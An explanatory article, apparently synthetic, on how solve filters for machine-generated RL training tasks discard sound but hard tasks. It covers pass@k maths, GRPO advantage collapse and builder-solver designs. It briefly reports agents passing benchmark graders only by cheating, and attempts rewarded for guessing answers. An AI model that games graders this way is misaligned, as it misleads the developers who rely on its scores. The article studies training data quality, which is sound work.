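# Screening filters that discard valid training tasks too hard for the model that built them

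## What makes a machine-generated training task usable?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models have used it heavily since OpenAI trained o1 on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The method needs many tasks, and good ones are expensive. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and task vendors for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, and mostly heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. Partly because of this cost, developers now have language models write many of the tasks.

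Model-written tasks are often faulty, so developers filter them automatically before using them for training. Many of these filters keep a task only if some model has already solved it. This removes many faulty tasks, but it also removes sound tasks that were merely too hard for the model doing the solving, and a stronger model might have learned something from those. How large this loss is, and whether it outweighs the harm the faulty tasks would have done, depends on how the tasks, graders and filters work.

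### The parts of a task

A training task needs an instruction, an environment and a grader, which is the program, answer key or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For example, a model with access to a Linux command line might be told to find the corrupted entries in a log file and write their count to a file called count.txt. The environment here is a container (an isolated, reproducible copy of a small computer system) with the log inside it. The grader can be a short script that opens count.txt after the attempt and checks whether it contains the right number, say 37.

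Real collections are similar. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes 37,484 tasks, each with a public instruction, a file that sets up the container, and private tests. In *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), the test script records its result as a reward of 1 or 0. *Tmax* (2026) treats exact text comparison, which the log task uses, as the legacy grading method and adds more tolerant ones, such as requiring a measurement to reach a threshold.

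In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce such tasks without human annotation. They kept 3,255, and log management is one of the largest categories. The model first writes the instruction and a section with exact file contents and expected results, which is hidden from any model that later attempts the task. It then writes the container definition and gets up to three rounds to repair it if the initial tests fail. Finally, it writes tests for the finished state, and the pipeline checks that these fail before any work is done.

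A task is *sound* if a solver could complete it as stated and its grader accepts correct attempts and rejects incorrect ones. Any other task is *broken*. Ordinary mistakes could break the log task. The model that wrote it might forget to put the log in the container, or the script might check only that count.txt exists, so an empty file would pass. Or the instruction might not define "corrupted", which could mean lines without a timestamp or lines that stop halfway, while the hidden answer follows only one of these readings. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* guards against this last fault by requiring that the instruction state, or the workspace reveal, everything the grader checks.

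A test run does not catch every fault. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires the grader to fail the untouched starting state and pass a reference state that the task generator can reach. The log task would meet both requirements with the answer 37 even if the log held 41 corrupted entries, because the same mistaken model supplied both the answer and the script. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a separate stage to test whether the grader matches the instruction, not just the reference state.

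### How scores become learning

The model in training, the *learner*, makes several attempts at the same task. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. The grader scores each one, and the training program then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. This scheme, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used 64 attempts per question. Each attempt gets a weight called its advantage:

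advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the standard deviation divides by the number of attempts, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Two possible outcomes of eight attempts at the log task work out as follows.

| Scores of the eight attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
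|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

In the upper row every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The update multiplies each attempt's contribution by its advantage, so the model learns nothing from the task. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, which applies to eight successes as well as eight failures. They trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and found a collapse rate of 28 to 45%. They describe this as a share of training batches, though their formula counts groups within a batch. In an extreme case from *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from this kind of training, the first serious run stayed at a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model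 could not do the chosen task at all.

A single success in a group of attempts provides a training signal, but a poor one. All of the positive signal comes from that one attempt, and *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes the signal in such groups as sparse and noisy. *Learning from Failures* (2026) also points out that all failures count equally. An attempt that reported 36 corrupted entries gets the same −0.38 as one that never opened the log.

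The zero-signal result roughly holds outside group-relative methods. PPO, an older algorithm, usually trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go and measures each attempt against that prediction. Foster and Foerster (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, show that the true advantage is still zero on a question the learner always fails, but that errors in the prediction can make the update slightly different from zero. A learner seems unlikely to gain anything from an update that consists of prediction error. They rank questions by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the learner's success rate. This score is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is one half.

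That success rate, the share of a given model's attempts that the grader accepts, is the *pass rate*. A related measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which for independent attempts equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the pass rate. The two can differ widely when the pass rate is low. A learner with a true pass rate of one in eight on the log task has a pass@8 of about 66%, so roughly one in three groups of eight attempts will contain no success. Eight failures are therefore weak evidence that the learner can't solve the task. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

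### What a failed attempt leaves open

A model might fail the log task because the task is broken, because the task is sound but hard, or because the model is too weak for a sound and fairly easy task. A single score of zero isn't enough to tell which.

A task's difficulty depends on the model attempting it. Gandhi and colleagues ran three small models on the same held-out set of tasks before training them, and the models passed 4.0%, 10.7% and 42.6%. After training on other tasks from the same pipeline, they passed 18.2%, 53.3% and 59.0%, so difficulty also changes as a model trains. Foster and Foerster, who trained a one-billion-parameter model, list a grade-school problem about the number of grapes in a fruit salad as "too hard" because all eight attempts at it failed at the start of training, although its written solution is only seven short lines.

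Pass rates do not separate broken tasks from hard ones either. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the production records of a benchmark of terminal tasks, including 555 submissions that never entered it. The mean pass rate was 0.17 for submissions rejected as ambiguous, 0.18 for those with broken or erratic setups, and 0.10 for a mixed category of overly narrow graders and excessive difficulty. These categories are rough because a language model assigned the rejection reasons in a single pass over the review threads.

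The *builder* is the model that writes the task, its environment and its grader. The *screening solver* attempts the task to determine whether it is kept, and the *learner* trains on the tasks that remain. *Endless Terminals* used separate models for these roles. One wrote the tasks, OpenAI's o3 attempted each task 16 times, and three small models trained on the tasks that o3 had solved at least once. A *solve filter* is a rule like this one, which keeps a task only if the screening solver succeeds at least a set number of times.

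Other arrangements combine or omit roles. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops from each batch every question on which the learner's own attempts all failed or all succeeded, so the learner does its own screening. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) has a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that trains on them, but no screening solver. Its filter applies fixed rules to the text of the task and the proposer's record of actions. In self-play, one model can write the tasks, attempt them and train on those that pass the filter. This removes the need for a stronger model, but the same misunderstanding can then affect both the grader and the attempt. A builder that takes "corrupted" to mean "lacking a timestamp" will write its grader that way, and may well read the word the same way when it attempts the task, and so pass.

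### Wrong decisions about tasks, and wrong scores for attempts

A filter faces sound and broken tasks and either keeps or discards each, which leaves two ways to go wrong.

| | The filter keeps the task | The filter discards the task |
|---|---|---|
| Sound task | Correct decision | **False rejection**: the log task works, but no screening attempt found the right count |
| Broken task | **False acceptance**: the hidden count is wrong, but a screening attempt made the same mistake and passed | Correct decision |

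A false acceptance leaves a broken task in the training set, where a developer can still find and remove it. A false rejection is harder to spot because the sound task ends up in the *discarded pool* with the other tasks the filter removed, many of which are broken and have the same record of failures.

A grading mistake on a single attempt wastes or misdirects one update, whereas a false rejection removes every update the task could have supplied. If the script for the log task times out once and gives 0 to the only correct count.txt among the eight attempts, all eight scores are 0 and the learner gets nothing from the task in that round, but the task is still available in the next. If instead the only attempt with a score of 1 guessed 37 without opening the log, the learner receives the full +2.65 push towards guessing.

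*DAPO* measures the effect of a similar mistake. The system cut off answers to valid questions when they ran past a length limit, and penalised those answers by default, even where the reasoning up to that point was sound. When the developers left the cut-off answers out of the training update, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36.

Mistakes in grading individual attempts can still lead to misjudging the task itself. A task whose grader always rejects correct work is broken by definition. When a filter requires only one success, a single undeserved pass is enough to admit a broken task.

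### Hard and impossible tasks look alike

The log task could have two versions. In the first, every entry carries a checksum, a short code computed from its contents, and the corrupted entries are those whose checksum does not match. The checksum is computed in an unusual way, which a note in the container explains. The second version is the same, except that the builder forgot to include the note. A model that cannot do the computation fails both versions eight times out of eight, so the two versions cannot be told apart from the scores alone.

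When a model earns no reward on a task, researchers may have to ask whether the task is solvable at all, even if they designed it themselves. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studies a search problem on a graph with ten paths of ten nodes each, on which every standard method earned zero reward. The same methods learned a version with three paths of three nodes. The paper can conclude that the larger task is solvable, but only because a change in the mix of training data eventually got learning started.

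When a model repeatedly fails a task, the suspicion that the task is broken is more often justified if a machine wrote it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 artificial websites with tasks for web agents, and their checks and repairs raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. If about half of an unchecked batch is infeasible, repeated failure on one of its tasks is weak evidence that the task is hard. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tries to separate hard tasks from broken ones by having GPT-5.4 judge each task against a list of quality criteria before a capable agent attempts it. Tasks that pass the review but defeat the agent are labeled clean but too hard, though "clean" here depends on a model's judgment of the task.

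Lue Chee Lip and colleagues have done the most careful sorting of unsolved tasks so far, examining 125 benchmark tasks that no agent had passed without cheating. For 78 of them, the task author's *reference solution*, a stored solution that the grader should accept, passed, and the team found no other disqualifying fault. The reference solution failed in 14 cases. In another 8, technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures. Agents could pass 4 only by cheating the grader, and the evidence on the remaining 21 was inconclusive. The count of 78 is provisional, because 53 of those tasks were checked with only one run of the reference solution. Two of the 125 tasks had the same leaderboard score of 0% for different reasons. Agents failed one, which was among the 78, in 33 attempts, with a median output of 275,373 tokens per failure. On the other, all 18 attempts crashed before any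 real work began.

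## What do screening filters require, and how much do they discard?

Task-building pipelines usually apply several checks in sequence, starting with those that take the least compute. The least demanding checks confirm only that the environment runs. Others check that the grader rejects an untouched environment and accepts a reference solution, that several generated solutions or tests agree, or that a model judges the task solvable. The most demanding require a screening solver to succeed, once or several times. A container that won't start is broken whichever model attempts the task, but a solver's success also depends on its ability, so filters that require success start to discard valid tasks along with broken ones.

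### Running the environment and the reference solution

The builder in *Endless Terminals* writes tests for both the starting state and the finished state. For the log task, the starting-state test would check that the container holds the log file. If the container still fails after repairs, the pipeline drops the task. This check catches a missing log file, but not an ambiguous instruction or a wrong hidden count.

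A reference solution is stronger evidence because it has to get from the starting state to one that the grader accepts. In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make this the main condition for admitting a task to training. They start from 100 existing terminal tasks and measure how often the learner passes each. A selection program then decides whether a language model should make the task harder, make it easier, or change it at about the same difficulty, aiming for a pass rate near one half. The language model rewrites the instruction, data files, reference solution, tests and container together. The new task enters training if its reference solution earns a reward of 1 and it passes some formal checks, such as one for overlap with the evaluation tasks. No model has to solve the new task from the instruction alone.

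The difficulty of the new task is therefore a guess. Wu and colleagues assume that an in-depth rewrite meant to make a task harder lowers the pass rate by 25 percentage points, so a task the learner passes 80% of the time should drop to 55%. They use these figures only to rank the options, and do not claim that every rewrite shifts the pass rate by that much. If a rewrite turns out far too hard, the task stays in the training set and gives the learner no signal, but a stronger learner could still use it.

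Training on tasks screened this way can improve a model. After training on 100 of them, a 35-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40.0% to 49.2% on one set of terminal tasks, tb-core, and from 23.0% to 29.4% on another, tb-2.0. Every rewriting recipe in the comparison used the same reference check, so the experiment cannot show whether a solve filter would have done better or worse.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek applies a reference check to software-repair tasks mined from GitHub. The reference solution for each task is a fix that a person already wrote, and it must turn at least one failing test into a passing one without breaking any test that passed before. The paper lists 24,667 such tasks and describes no requirement that a model solve them. A person wrote the fix and an agent set up the environment, whereas in *Envs-FORGE* one model rewrites both the solution and the tests,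 so a single misunderstanding can end up in both.

### Agreement between solutions and tests

A pipeline without a trusted solution can generate many solutions and many tests, run every solution against every test, and look for agreement. *Powering Verifiable Learning via Automated Evolutionary Data Synthesis* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called EvoSyn, which ranks the tests for each problem and keeps the best. A language model repeatedly revises the ranking program, and the developers score each revision on problems that already have human-written tests.

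The best program they found gives a solution more credit the more tests it passes. It then ranks a test higher when the solutions that pass it have much more credit than those that fail it. Suppose four generated solutions to the log task report 37, 37, 36 and 40. All four pass a test that checks only whether count.txt exists, so that test doesn't distinguish between them. Only the first two pass a test that expects 37, so that test ranks higher. It would rank higher even if the log held 41 corrupted entries, because the program ranks tests using only which solutions pass which tests.

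The human-written tests show how often this goes wrong. The ranking program succeeded on a problem if the solution it ranked best passed the human tests, and if the solutions it ranked best and worst had the same results on those tests as on the generated test it selected. The best program met both conditions on about 59% of the problems, over ten percentage points more than the starting version. A further step removes some problems, so this figure describes the ranking program and not the finished dataset.

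In that step, Du and colleagues discard any problem whose tests all rank equally, which they take as a sign that the tests are unreliable or the problem is trivial. But a hard problem can also produce equal ranks, if none of the generated solutions is correct and every test rightly rejects all of them. Although EvoSyn sets no minimum pass rate, it can still discard sound tasks because the solving model was too weak.

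### A model's judgment

A model can also judge a task without solving it, as GPT-5.4 does in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reverses the usual solve requirement for its search questions. One agent explores web pages about an obscure person, place or thing and writes a question with an answer. Several agents with different settings then try to answer it, and a verification agent with its own search tool checks all the answers in several passes. The pipeline keeps the question only if the verification agent finds the first agent's answer correct and all the others wrong.

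The filter therefore treats a question as too easy if any answering agent gets it right, and it relies on the verification agent alone to separate hard questions from faulty ones. This is plausible for search, where confirming a proposed answer takes far less work than finding it. But a model must still detect when a question has two defensible answers, and DeepSeek built the whole pipeline on its own model. The paper lists 50,275 search tasks, more than in any other category of its agent training.

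### At least one success

Gandhi and colleagues use no reference solution, so a successful attempt is their only direct evidence that a task can be done. The first three of the pipeline's four stages produce the instruction, the container and the completion tests. To vary the tasks, the pipeline randomly picks a category, a complexity level and a scenario, such as a data analyst processing spreadsheets, each time it requests an instruction. In the fourth stage, o3 attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt passes.

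In each attempt, o3 issues a command, reads the output and continues until it declares the task complete or reaches its action limit. The setup is deliberately simple, allowing one command per turn and no interactive programs such as the text editor vim. Some failures may therefore come from the setup or the action limit rather than the task.

The last stage discards candidates that o3 failed in all 16 attempts. This removes about half of them and leaves 3,255 tasks, so about 6,500 candidates must have reached o3, which means more than 100,000 separate sessions. Of the tasks kept, o3 solved roughly half in every attempt, so it always succeeded on about a quarter of the candidates and had mixed results on another quarter.

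Gandhi and colleagues describe the discarded half as underspecified or invalid, but sixteen failures do not establish that, and some of those tasks may have been sound. They describe the tasks they kept more carefully, noting that all are "by construction" within reach of current frontier models.

The synthetic environments in *DeepSeek-V3.2* must also yield at least one success, but DeepSeek allows many more attempts and deliberately makes the tasks hard. An agent collects data on a subject such as travel, stores it in a database and writes tools for querying it. The agent then writes a simple task and two programs, one that solves the task using only the tools and one that checks the result. It makes the task harder in steps, updating both programs each time. One resulting task takes a long search to solve, though a short program can check the answer. It asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou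 that repeats no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant and keeps the second day's other spending within limits that depend on the price of the hotel.

When the checking program rejects the solution, the agent may change either program until the two agree. It can therefore break a correct solution to fit a faulty checker, or break a correct checker to fit a faulty solution. If a solver working from the task and its tools succeeds, that is better evidence that the task is valid, though DeepSeek's builder and solver were closely related models and may share misunderstandings.

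DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on these tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 and kept only those with at least one success in 100 attempts. The paper does not make clear whether the attempts came before or during training. If they came during training, the solver was improving as it screened, and the filter was more lenient than one that uses a fixed model. DeepSeek kept 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, from a starting pool described only as "thousands".

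These tasks were much harder for their builder, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, than most *Endless Terminals* tasks were for o3. On a random sample of 50, the builder scored 12% and the best closed model scored 62%. So a filter that requires a success can still keep difficult tasks. The extra attempts and the repeated hardening probably both contributed, but DeepSeek did not test them separately.

In *SearchArt*, Mei, Yu and colleagues (2026) train search agents on questions that they screen with two models of different strength. After removing badly formed questions, they have a baseline model answer the rest without tools. If it succeeds even once, they drop the question or give it lower priority, since the model may have answered from memory. The same model then tries again with search tools. Questions that it answers correctly in at most half of its attempts, including those it never gets right, go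 to a stronger agent. If that agent never succeeds either, they discard the question.

*SearchArt* does not discard a question just because the baseline fails to answer it with tools. The paper acknowledges that such a question may be invalid or just too hard for the baseline, so the pipeline uses a stronger agent to distinguish the two cases. If the stronger agent also fails, the question could still be either invalid or too hard, but the pipeline has no other model to try. It discards the question because it cannot show that an answer is reachable.

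### Several successes, or a band of pass rates

*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) requires more than one success. Its tasks span several online services, for example reserving a restaurant that suits a flight's arrival time and a hotel's location. The pipeline first plans and carries out a series of actions, then writes the instruction from what they achieved. It also tests the grader on deliberately wrong results, such as runs with a step left out.

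A task must then pass two checks. First, the pipeline resets the services and replays the stored actions, which must produce the same accepted result. This shows that the goal is reachable, but the instruction could still omit information that the stored actions depend on. In the second check, an agent that sees only the instruction and the available tools makes five attempts, and at least two must succeed. Requiring a second success makes it less likely that a task passes because of a lucky guess, although a consistent loophole in the grader could let two wrong attempts pass. Yu and colleagues do not name the agent in their account of the filter.

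The strictness of these rules depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the screening solver passes a sound task 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, a rule requiring one success in 16 attempts keeps the task about 56% of the time, and a rule requiring one success in 100 keeps it about 99% of the time. A rule requiring two successes in five attempts keeps it only about 2% of the time.

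Some filters also set an upper limit on the pass rate, so tasks must fall within a band. *DAPO* uses the widest possible band, dropping only questions that the learner always fails or always solves. Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, also selects tasks for its general-agent collection by a band of pass rates. The upper limit removes tasks the learner can no longer learn from, but it makes sense only if the screening solver is about as capable as the learner. An upper limit based on o3's results would have removed about half of the tasks in *Endless Terminals*, while the weakest of the three learners was passing only 4% of its attempts on similar tasks.

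### How much the filters discard

The table covers the rules that use a reference solution or a solver's attempts. "Not stated" means the paper gives no figure in its account of the filter.

| Source | Rule for keeping a task | Screening solver | Attempts | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Reference solution earns a reward of 1 | None | None | Not stated |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, code repair | Human fix repairs at least one test and breaks none | None | None | Not stated |
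| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, search | Stored answer judged correct, all other answers judged wrong | Several agents with different settings | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gandhi and colleagues | At least one success | o3 | 16 | About half |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, synthetic environments | At least one success | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | Not stated |
| *SearchArt* | Baseline fails without tools; stronger agent succeeds at least once on the harder questions | Baseline model, then a stronger agent | The same number at each stage, not stated | Not stated |
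| Yu and colleagues | Replay passes, and at least two attempts succeed | Unnamed agent | 5 | Not stated |

Only one row in the table gives the share of tasks discarded. That figure, "about half", covers only the last stage, and Gandhi and colleagues do not say how many tasks they had already lost because the container would not build. Without a discard rate, nobody outside the project can put an upper limit on the number of valid tasks lost.

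Other figures in these papers are not discard rates, although they look like them. Yu and colleagues report 51,566 candidate tasks and trained on 2,954, a drop of 94%. They counted the candidates before filling in the data and running any acceptance checks, so most of that drop may have nothing to do with failed attempts. Wu and colleagues created 203 task folders and made 291 generation attempts to obtain 100 accepted tasks. Those totals include repairs, and the run stopped at 100 accepted tasks, so the totals measure the work involved more than the share of tasks that failed.

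### What buyers of tasks ask for

Companies that buy tasks face the same problem. The people Barber and Denain interviewed distrusted tasks with a pass rate of zero, because such tasks may be impossible or wrongly graded.

A pass rate of 2 to 3% is a stricter threshold than one success in 64 or 128 attempts, which are observed rates of 1.6% and 0.8%. A sound task with a true pass rate of 2% has about a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts and about an 8% chance of failing all 128. Doubling the number of attempts therefore keeps many hard tasks that would otherwise be discarded, but it also doubles the compute needed to screen every task that never passes.

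According to the interviews, a task with a pass rate of zero could also be acceptable if a second person had solved it without seeing the solution. That person's success shows that the instruction is sufficient and that the grader accepts at least one independent correct solution, however weak the available models are. This check requires a person with the right skills for every task, which is easier to justify when each task costs hundreds or thousands of dollars than when a model writes thousands of them automatically.

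## How does a solve requirement cap the difficulty of what survives?

A sound task becomes less likely to survive a solve filter as the screening solver's pass rate on it falls, and below some pass rate almost no tasks survive. The difficulty at which this happens varies, depending mainly on the solver's ability, the number of attempts and what the rule counts as success.

### The chance of surviving *k* attempts

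A filter that asks for at least one success in *k* attempts discards a sound task only if every attempt fails. It therefore keeps the task with a probability equal to the screening solver's pass@*k*, which for independent attempts and a pass rate of *p* is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Gandhi and colleagues use this rule with *k* = 16. Yu and colleagues ask for two successes in five attempts, which also discards the task when exactly one attempt succeeds, so the chance of keeping it is

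1 − (1 − *p*)^5 − 5*p*(1 − *p*)^4

| Screening solver's pass rate | Kept by one success in 16 | Kept by one success in 128 | Kept by two successes in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 47% |
| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 5% | 56% | 99.9% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% | 72% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 0.001% |

With 16 attempts, the filter loses about one in five sound tasks that the solver passes 10% of the time, and about six in seven of those it passes 1% of the time. When the pass rate *p* is very low, a task's chance of surviving a filter with *k* attempts is roughly *kp*, so a tenfold drop in pass rate makes survival about ten times less likely. Under the two-in-five rule, the chance is roughly 10*p*², so the same drop makes survival about a hundred times less likely.

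More attempts make a hard task more likely to pass the filter, but by the same formula they also make a flawed task more likely to pass. If the hidden answer to the log task is a wrong count that a careless attempt happens to match 1% of the time, the task has a 15% chance of passing with 16 attempts and a 72% chance with 128.

### How far extra attempts reach

A simple model shows what these pass rates mean in terms of difficulty. It is an illustration, not a fit to data. Give the solver an ability *a* and the task a difficulty *d* on the same scale, and let the pass rate follow a logistic curve:

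*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

When *d* equals *a*, the solver's pass rate is 50%. It falls to 27% on a task one unit harder and to about 5% on a task three units harder.

Half of the sound tasks at a given difficulty survive when (1 − *p*)^*k* = 1/2. Substituting the logistic curve gives

*d* − *a* = −ln(2^(1/*k*) − 1) ≈ ln *k* + 0.37

where the approximation is close once *k* is more than a few. With 16 attempts the halfway point lies 3.1 units above the solver's even-odds point, at a pass rate of 4.2%. With 128 attempts it lies 5.2 units above, at a pass rate of 0.54%. Eight times the compute has bought 2.1 units, and the next 2.1 units would take 1,024 attempts per task.

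A stronger screening solver raises the even-odds point. In this model, a solver 2.1 units more able keeps as much with 16 attempts as the weaker one does with 128. The cap still exists, but it depends on the stronger solver, as with the second agent in *SearchArt*. A filter based on o3 leaves plenty of difficult tasks for a three-billion-parameter learner, but it would limit a learner as capable as o3.

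*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures difficulty by adding up, over the steps of a solution, how unusual each situation is and how rarely it calls for the skill needed there, both as negative log-probabilities. A long task can therefore be hard even if each step is routine. On this measure too, the difficulty a solver can reach grows slowly with the number of attempts. If a solver gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, a filter that allows 16 attempts keeps half of the sound tasks that need 30 steps. Allowing 128 attempts raises the length at which half survive to only about 50 steps.

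### Shared failures and limits on each attempt

These figures are optimistic, because the logistic curve gives every task of the same difficulty the same pass rate. A real solver may misread one instruction on every attempt and understand another, equally hard one every time. Suppose the tasks at some difficulty have an average pass rate of 5%. If each has exactly that rate, 56% survive 16 attempts. If half have a pass rate of 10% and the rest have zero, only 41% survive, and no number of attempts can raise the share above 50%. When a model fails the same tasks on every attempt, trying another model with different habits may solve more of them than giving the first model more attempts.

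Limits on turns, time or tokens can reduce the pass rate to zero. If the log task needs 40 commands and the solver may issue only 30, the solver fails however able it is, and raising *k* does not help. Gandhi and colleagues found that their best trained model, even with 64 turns allowed, ran out of turns on 26% of the tasks it never solved in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark written by people. That model is much weaker than o3, so the figure does not show how often the action limit stopped o3 during screening.

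Time limits can also remove a task without the solver failing it. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, had a model plant bugs in working software, then gave the same model three attempts of up to 30 minutes to repair each one. An attempt that timed out or crashed received no score, and they dropped bugs with fewer than two scored attempts. In their largest set, this removed 642 of the 2,399 bugs that had at least one scored attempt. Some of the unscored attempts failed for technical reasons, but the rule is also more likely to remove bugs that take a long time to find.

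### Agreement rules discard hard tasks sooner

A filter based on agreement accepts an answer because several attempts produced it, so a single correct attempt is not enough.

Suppose a model attempts a question three times and the filter requires two matching answers. If the wrong answers all differ, only correct ones can match, and the filter keeps the question with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, where *p* is the model's pass rate on that question. At a pass rate of 30%, this probability is 22%, whereas a filter with a reliable grader that required one success in three would keep the question 66% of the time.

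Extra attempts can even reduce the share of sound questions kept if the filter requires a majority to be correct. At the same pass rate of 30%, requiring a majority of 16 answers to be correct keeps under 3% of sound questions, while requiring one success in 16 keeps 99.7%. A majority rule rarely keeps questions with pass rates well below 50%, because the correct answer usually lacks a majority. If many attempts give the same wrong answer, the filter may keep the question with that answer attached. For example, if the solver takes "corrupted" to mean "lacking a timestamp" in all three attempts, they will agree on a count even if the instruction meant something else.

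Wolf and colleagues keep a mathematics problem only if two models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Phi-4, give the same answer in all four attempts, two per model. If each answer were independently correct with probability *p*, the rule would keep *p*^4 of the sound problems, or less than 1% at a pass rate of 30%. In practice, a model that is right once is more likely to be right again, which makes the rule less severe. Both models are larger than the solvers the problems are meant for, so some of the remaining problems can still be hard for those solvers. But the rule removes most problems that are too hard for the two larger models before Wolf and colleagues calculate their mathematics results.

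The next table compares the rules on the logistic scale, assuming independent attempts and scattered wrong answers.

| Rule | Pass rate at which half the sound tasks survive | Distance above the even-odds point |
|---|---|---|
| One success in 128 | 0.54% | 5.2 |
| One success in 16 | 4.2% | 3.1 |
| Two successes in 5 | 31% | 0.8 |
| Two of three answers agree | 50% | 0 |
| All four answers agree | 84% | −1.7 |

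### Hidden information lets a builder exceed its own reach

If the filter requires a working reference solution but doesn't require the builder to solve the task from the instruction alone, difficulty is capped by what the builder can construct, which may be well beyond what it could solve. The builder of the log task, for example, can write a script that damages exactly 37 entries, so it knows the count without having to detect the damage. A solver sees only the finished log and has to find the damaged entries.

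The more the hidden information helps, the further a task can exceed what the builder could solve without it. Scrambling a file is often easier than unscrambling it, so a builder that keeps the original can pose a very hard recovery task. But if the task is to make a program run twice as fast, the builder usually has to find the speed-up itself, and knowing the grader's contents helps little.

Wolf and colleagues have a model, Qwen3.5-27B, plant bugs by editing a working code repository. They accept a bug if the edit applies cleanly, the tests are unchanged and still run, and at least one test that used to pass now fails. Undoing the edit repairs the software, so a solution exists however hard the bug is to find. Before any training of the builder, the same model failed every scored attempt on 17 of 101 such bugs. Each bug had only two or three scored attempts, and a solver with a true pass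 rate of 20% would fail all three about half the time. Still, a rule requiring at least one success would have discarded those 17 bugs.

Fan and colleagues have a group of model agents rewrite each of 500 terminal tasks up to 15 times. Each rewrite adds steps to the expected solution, changes a situation the solver will meet, or replaces a required skill. To be accepted, a rewrite needs a reference solution that passes, an empty solution that fails, and approval from a model that checks it against a list of quality criteria. No model has to solve the task from its instruction.

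They then gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Tencent's Hy4 preview eight attempts at each task. When the agents could rewrite more than one step at a time, all three models' pass rates fell to zero over the generations. A filter that required one success in eight attempts would have discarded every task in the last generations, even with the strongest of the three models as its solver. Claude Opus 5 also built the tasks in the paper's training comparison. If it built the tasks in this experiment too, it made tasks that it could not solve.

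The result is weaker evidence of how difficult the last generations are. Once every attempt fails, further rewriting may make the tasks harder, or it may break them in ways the reference solution and quality check do not catch. Fan and colleagues stopped at 15 generations because pass rates could no longer show whether another rewrite had any effect.

### Caps in the builder's reward

A solve requirement can also cap difficulty before any filter runs. Some systems train the builder by reinforcement learning and reward it only for tasks that a solver sometimes completes. The builder then learns to write fewer tasks that the solver always or never completes, and researchers can't inspect the tasks it never writes the way they could inspect discarded ones.

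The idea is older than its use with language models. In a maze experiment, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a level designer alongside a learner. A designer that earns reward simply for making the learner fail tends to wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze. The designer's reward approximates the learner's regret, the gap between its result and the best possible one:

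reward = antagonist's best return − learner's average return

In an unsolvable maze, neither agent earns a reward, so the designer earns zero. If the antagonist reaches the goal and the learner doesn't, the designer earns a positive reward, and the antagonist's success shows that the maze is solvable. But a solvable maze that neither agent solves also earns the designer zero, so the antagonist's ability caps the difficulty of the mazes that are rewarded.

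Within that range, the reward can favour the easier mazes. If agents get more reward for finishing quickly, the antagonist scores highest on an easy maze, so the designer does best with the easiest one that the learner still fails. As the learner improves, the designer has to move to harder mazes to keep its reward. Learners trained this way solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for learners trained against a designer rewarded only for making them fail. The original method was not always competitive, but *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) proposes fixes, including a bonus for more random behaviour, that let it match methods that replay earlier levels.

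*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to write programming puzzles and to solve them. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As solver, it may have to predict the output or find an input that produces it. Here, too, hidden information helps the proposer make hard puzzles. If it writes a program that scrambles the input, it already has an answer that the solver may find very hard to recover.

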